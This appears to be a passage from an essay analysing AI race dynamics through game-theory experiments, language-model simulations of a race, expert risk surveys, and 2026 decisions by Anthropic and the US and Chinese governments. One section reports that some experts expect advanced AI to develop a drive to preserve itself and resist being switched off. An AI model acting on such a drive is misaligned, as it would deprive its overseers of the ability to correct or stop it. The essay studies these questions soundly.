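| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

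A player does better by choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 0.515 if its rival is safe, or below about 0.921 if its rival is unsafe. Below the lower threshold, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Unsafe. Between the two thresholds, both choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria, which creates a trust problem like the one in the models of pausing. Above the higher threshold, both choose Safe.

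Those thresholds hold only for players who never change their choice. Domingos and Han also consider two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. With these strategies available, the model predicts unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, it predicts that players will start with Safe and copy each other, so they keep choosing Safe.

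People responded to the risk much less than that. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be safer than the 60 percent group, but it was not.

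The 10 percent group, which was added later, was significantly less safe than the other two in a direct comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. In one regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4. This supports models in which actors respond to each other over time, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which everyone chooses once. The result doesn't show why people responded, and they may have been retaliating, imitating or trying not to lose.

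The finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each half step by which a player trailed raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about 16 percent. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression that assumes the same effect in every situation shows no reliable link between trailing and unsafe play. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

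### Risk attitudes and the missing shared catastrophe

Domingos and Han measured attitudes to risk. Before the race, each person chose one of six gambles on a coin flip, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe. This is some evidence that competition can matter more than temperament, but it is weak evidence about the risk aversion parameter θ in Jones's models, because the largest possible payout was £1.40, and people who gamble freely with that amount may be very cautious about their lives.

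A more serious limit is that the setback hits only a winner or a tied player. A player who falls behind keeps its earnings whatever happens to the rival, but falling behind would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe.

Players would have less reason to play safe if a single draw decided whether both lost everything. At a maximum risk of 95 percent, two unsafe players would each expect 3.4 units under either rule. In the actual experiment, a player who switched to Safe would lose the race but keep 5.4, so switching pays. With a shared draw, switching would leave only 0.27. Both playing unsafe would then be an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty, because the danger would reduce the payoffs from staying unsafe and from switching in the same proportion. Tan's catastrophe loss cancels for a similar reason.

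The experiment also gave both players in a pair the same maximum risk, so it could not show how a worried actor behaves against an unworried one. It could not test the saviour premium, the extra gain from beating a rival seen as less safe, because a rival's setback did not harm the other player.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with 60 records of play for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 22 and 33 percent.

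The next table compares responses to risk. The first row shows the evolutionary version of Domingos and Han's model, as reconstructed by Pham and colleagues.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
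| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but far less sharply than the theory predicts. The two GPT models showed no clear response. Claude Opus 5, which the table omits, came closer to the predicted switch, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Pham and colleagues found that people differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. A clustering program sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A model can therefore match people's average and still behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor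 of people's choices, barely helped to predict the model's.

The experiment does not settle whether more competitors make a race worse. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model showed a steady trend, and even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

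Pham and colleagues assigned the models attitudes to risk, rather than measuring them, by describing the company's executive in the prompt as anything from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most willing to gamble raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's gamble choices were almost uncorrelated with their unsafe play (−0.015). The two results are not comparable, because the human result measures a disposition and the model result measures the effect of an instruction. But the model result means that a simulated race can produce almost any level of caution its designer writes into the prompt.

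It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The game results are a poor basis for predicting what companies or governments would do. The rules were the same, so the language models did not face a shared catastrophe either.

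### How far experts disagree

Surveys measure concern more directly. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording the question in three ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The medians were the 5 and 10 percent given earlier, but the means were 14 to 19 percent because a minority gave very high figures. For one wording, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. Two developers whose estimates were drawn at random from these answers could easily differ by more than the gap between racing and pausing in the earlier examples.

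Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. Yet 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many researchers who see a real danger would therefore spend more on safety without slowing down, even if a slowdown applied to everyone and they lost no ground to rivals.

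These figures call for some caution because only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

More recent forecasts link the danger to the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which is close to the mechanism in Gan's model and in Fudenberg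 and Koh's.

Even the figure for rapid progress is slightly below the 11.8 percent required in Gan's calibration. The comparison is rough because the survey question excludes cases where humans lose control but few people die, while Gan's figure covers only the takeoff period.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind such numbers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that people can switch off a misbehaving system, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tends to want AGI sooner.

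The two camps differ in their beliefs about how likely catastrophe is and how hard safety is to achieve. They could differ just as much in their values, because Field did not ask how bad a catastrophe would be or how much risk was worth taking.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 15 percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the link is weak overall. The correlation between knowing another central concept, instrumental convergence, and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. When Field gave participants short articles about AI safety, their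 views hardly changed, which suggests that information alone may not change an unconcerned developer's mind.

About a tenth of the people Field contacted replied to the survey. Roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had attended the same fellowship, so the survey is better evidence that the two camps exist than of how large they are.

### Leaders who name a high risk and continue

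Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent, yet continue to develop AI. They took the individual figures from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause.

Amodei's estimate covers more than the term "p(doom)" suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate includes misuse by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself. It is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk or of the danger from Anthropic's own systems.

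The models can explain these leaders' conduct in several ways without assuming that they disbelieve their own numbers or do not care. In Jones's model of a single gamble, an actor who is not very averse to risk, or who expects AI to lengthen lives greatly, could accept a risk of that size even without a rival.

Rivalry is another possible explanation. As in the earlier example of four firms, a company may do better to stay in a race with a negative expected value, because leaving would expose it to much of the same danger with no chance of the prize. The decision depends on how much the risk would fall if the company stopped, whereas the leaders' estimates are of the total risk.

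Profit-seeking could also explain this conduct, since a company bears only part of the harm. Executives may also be speaking strategically, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and they may hope for regulation that burdens competitors more than their own company.

An offer of joint restraint would help distinguish these explanations. A leader who races only because others do would accept the offer, but one who thinks the gamble is worth taking, or who mainly wants profits soon, would refuse it.

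### Anthropic's choices in 2026

Anthropic is the most useful case because it has stated its concern most openly while remaining a leading developer. It explains this choice in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its published principles for its Claude models. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety.

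This is almost exactly the reasoning behind the saviour premium. Like Tan's model, it depends on the assumptions that rivals are less safe and that holding back would not delay them much. The argument may be sincere, but a company interested only in revenue would also stay at the frontier, so staying there is weak evidence of sincerity.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh's model and the extension of Roussel and colleagues' model predict that a worried actor may do this when a less worried rival keeps racing. Commercial pressure would also give a company reason to do this, since a pause costs more as its sales grow.

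The decision and Amodei's call for pacing in September fit a company that will slow down with others but not alone. The support that rivals' leaders voiced for pacing is harder to interpret. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, every player would prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing, so stating that preference reveals little about what a player would do. A leading company might also welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead, and any company can endorse a limit at little risk if it does not expect to be bound by it.

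The companies also differed over whether they needed an antitrust waiver first. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The chatbot subscribers who brought the lawsuit allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an unlawful agreement. Legal risk may therefore be another reason for a company to support pacing in public and do little about it. The White House Accord that followed set no limit on speed, so it did not test whether any of the companies would accept one.

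Actions that cost money are better evidence of concern than statements. Anthropic at first voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. Withholding a finished product gives up revenue, which is consistent with real concern, but it can also build a reputation for responsibility, and it doesn't require a company to slow its research. In most of the race models, the danger depends on how fast capabilities grow, so delaying a release only partly matches the restraint in those models.

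On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments.

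In Tan's model, a company can warn about a danger and race towards it without contradiction, so Anthropic's position is coherent. The result can still be bad, because two companies that each believe they are the safer one can both deploy at an expected loss. The dispute therefore depends on two questions of fact.

One is whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals by enough to matter, which a company is badly placed to judge about itself.

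Another question is whether Anthropic's presence makes rivals race harder. Players in the laboratory experiment were ready to match an unsafe rival, which gives some support to critics who think it does. Anthropic's defence would be stronger if rivals also copied its precautions. The experiment is consistent with that possibility, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so.

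### What the two governments say

President Trump's statements about AI risk changed quickly during the autumn. On September 14, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that by early November he did not mind "guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

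Chinese statements expressed concern more consistently. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. After Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that month, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

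Trump's and China's statements do not show whether either state's C, the cost it assigns to a catastrophe, is above the threshold at which a joint pause becomes possible. A state in a trust game, where it will hold back if its rival does, would set the condition Trump set about China, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma could set the same condition while planning to race. China's warnings are consistent with a high perceived loss, but they would also serve a country that is behind and would gain if the leading country slowed down. Both governments also have audiences at home and abroad to reassure.

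On June 12, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This was the clearest American action of the year, but its motive is also ambiguous. A government worried about what the models could do might restrict them, but one worried mainly about catastrophe would have little reason to single out foreigners. The suspension fits better with trying to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries or protect a lead.
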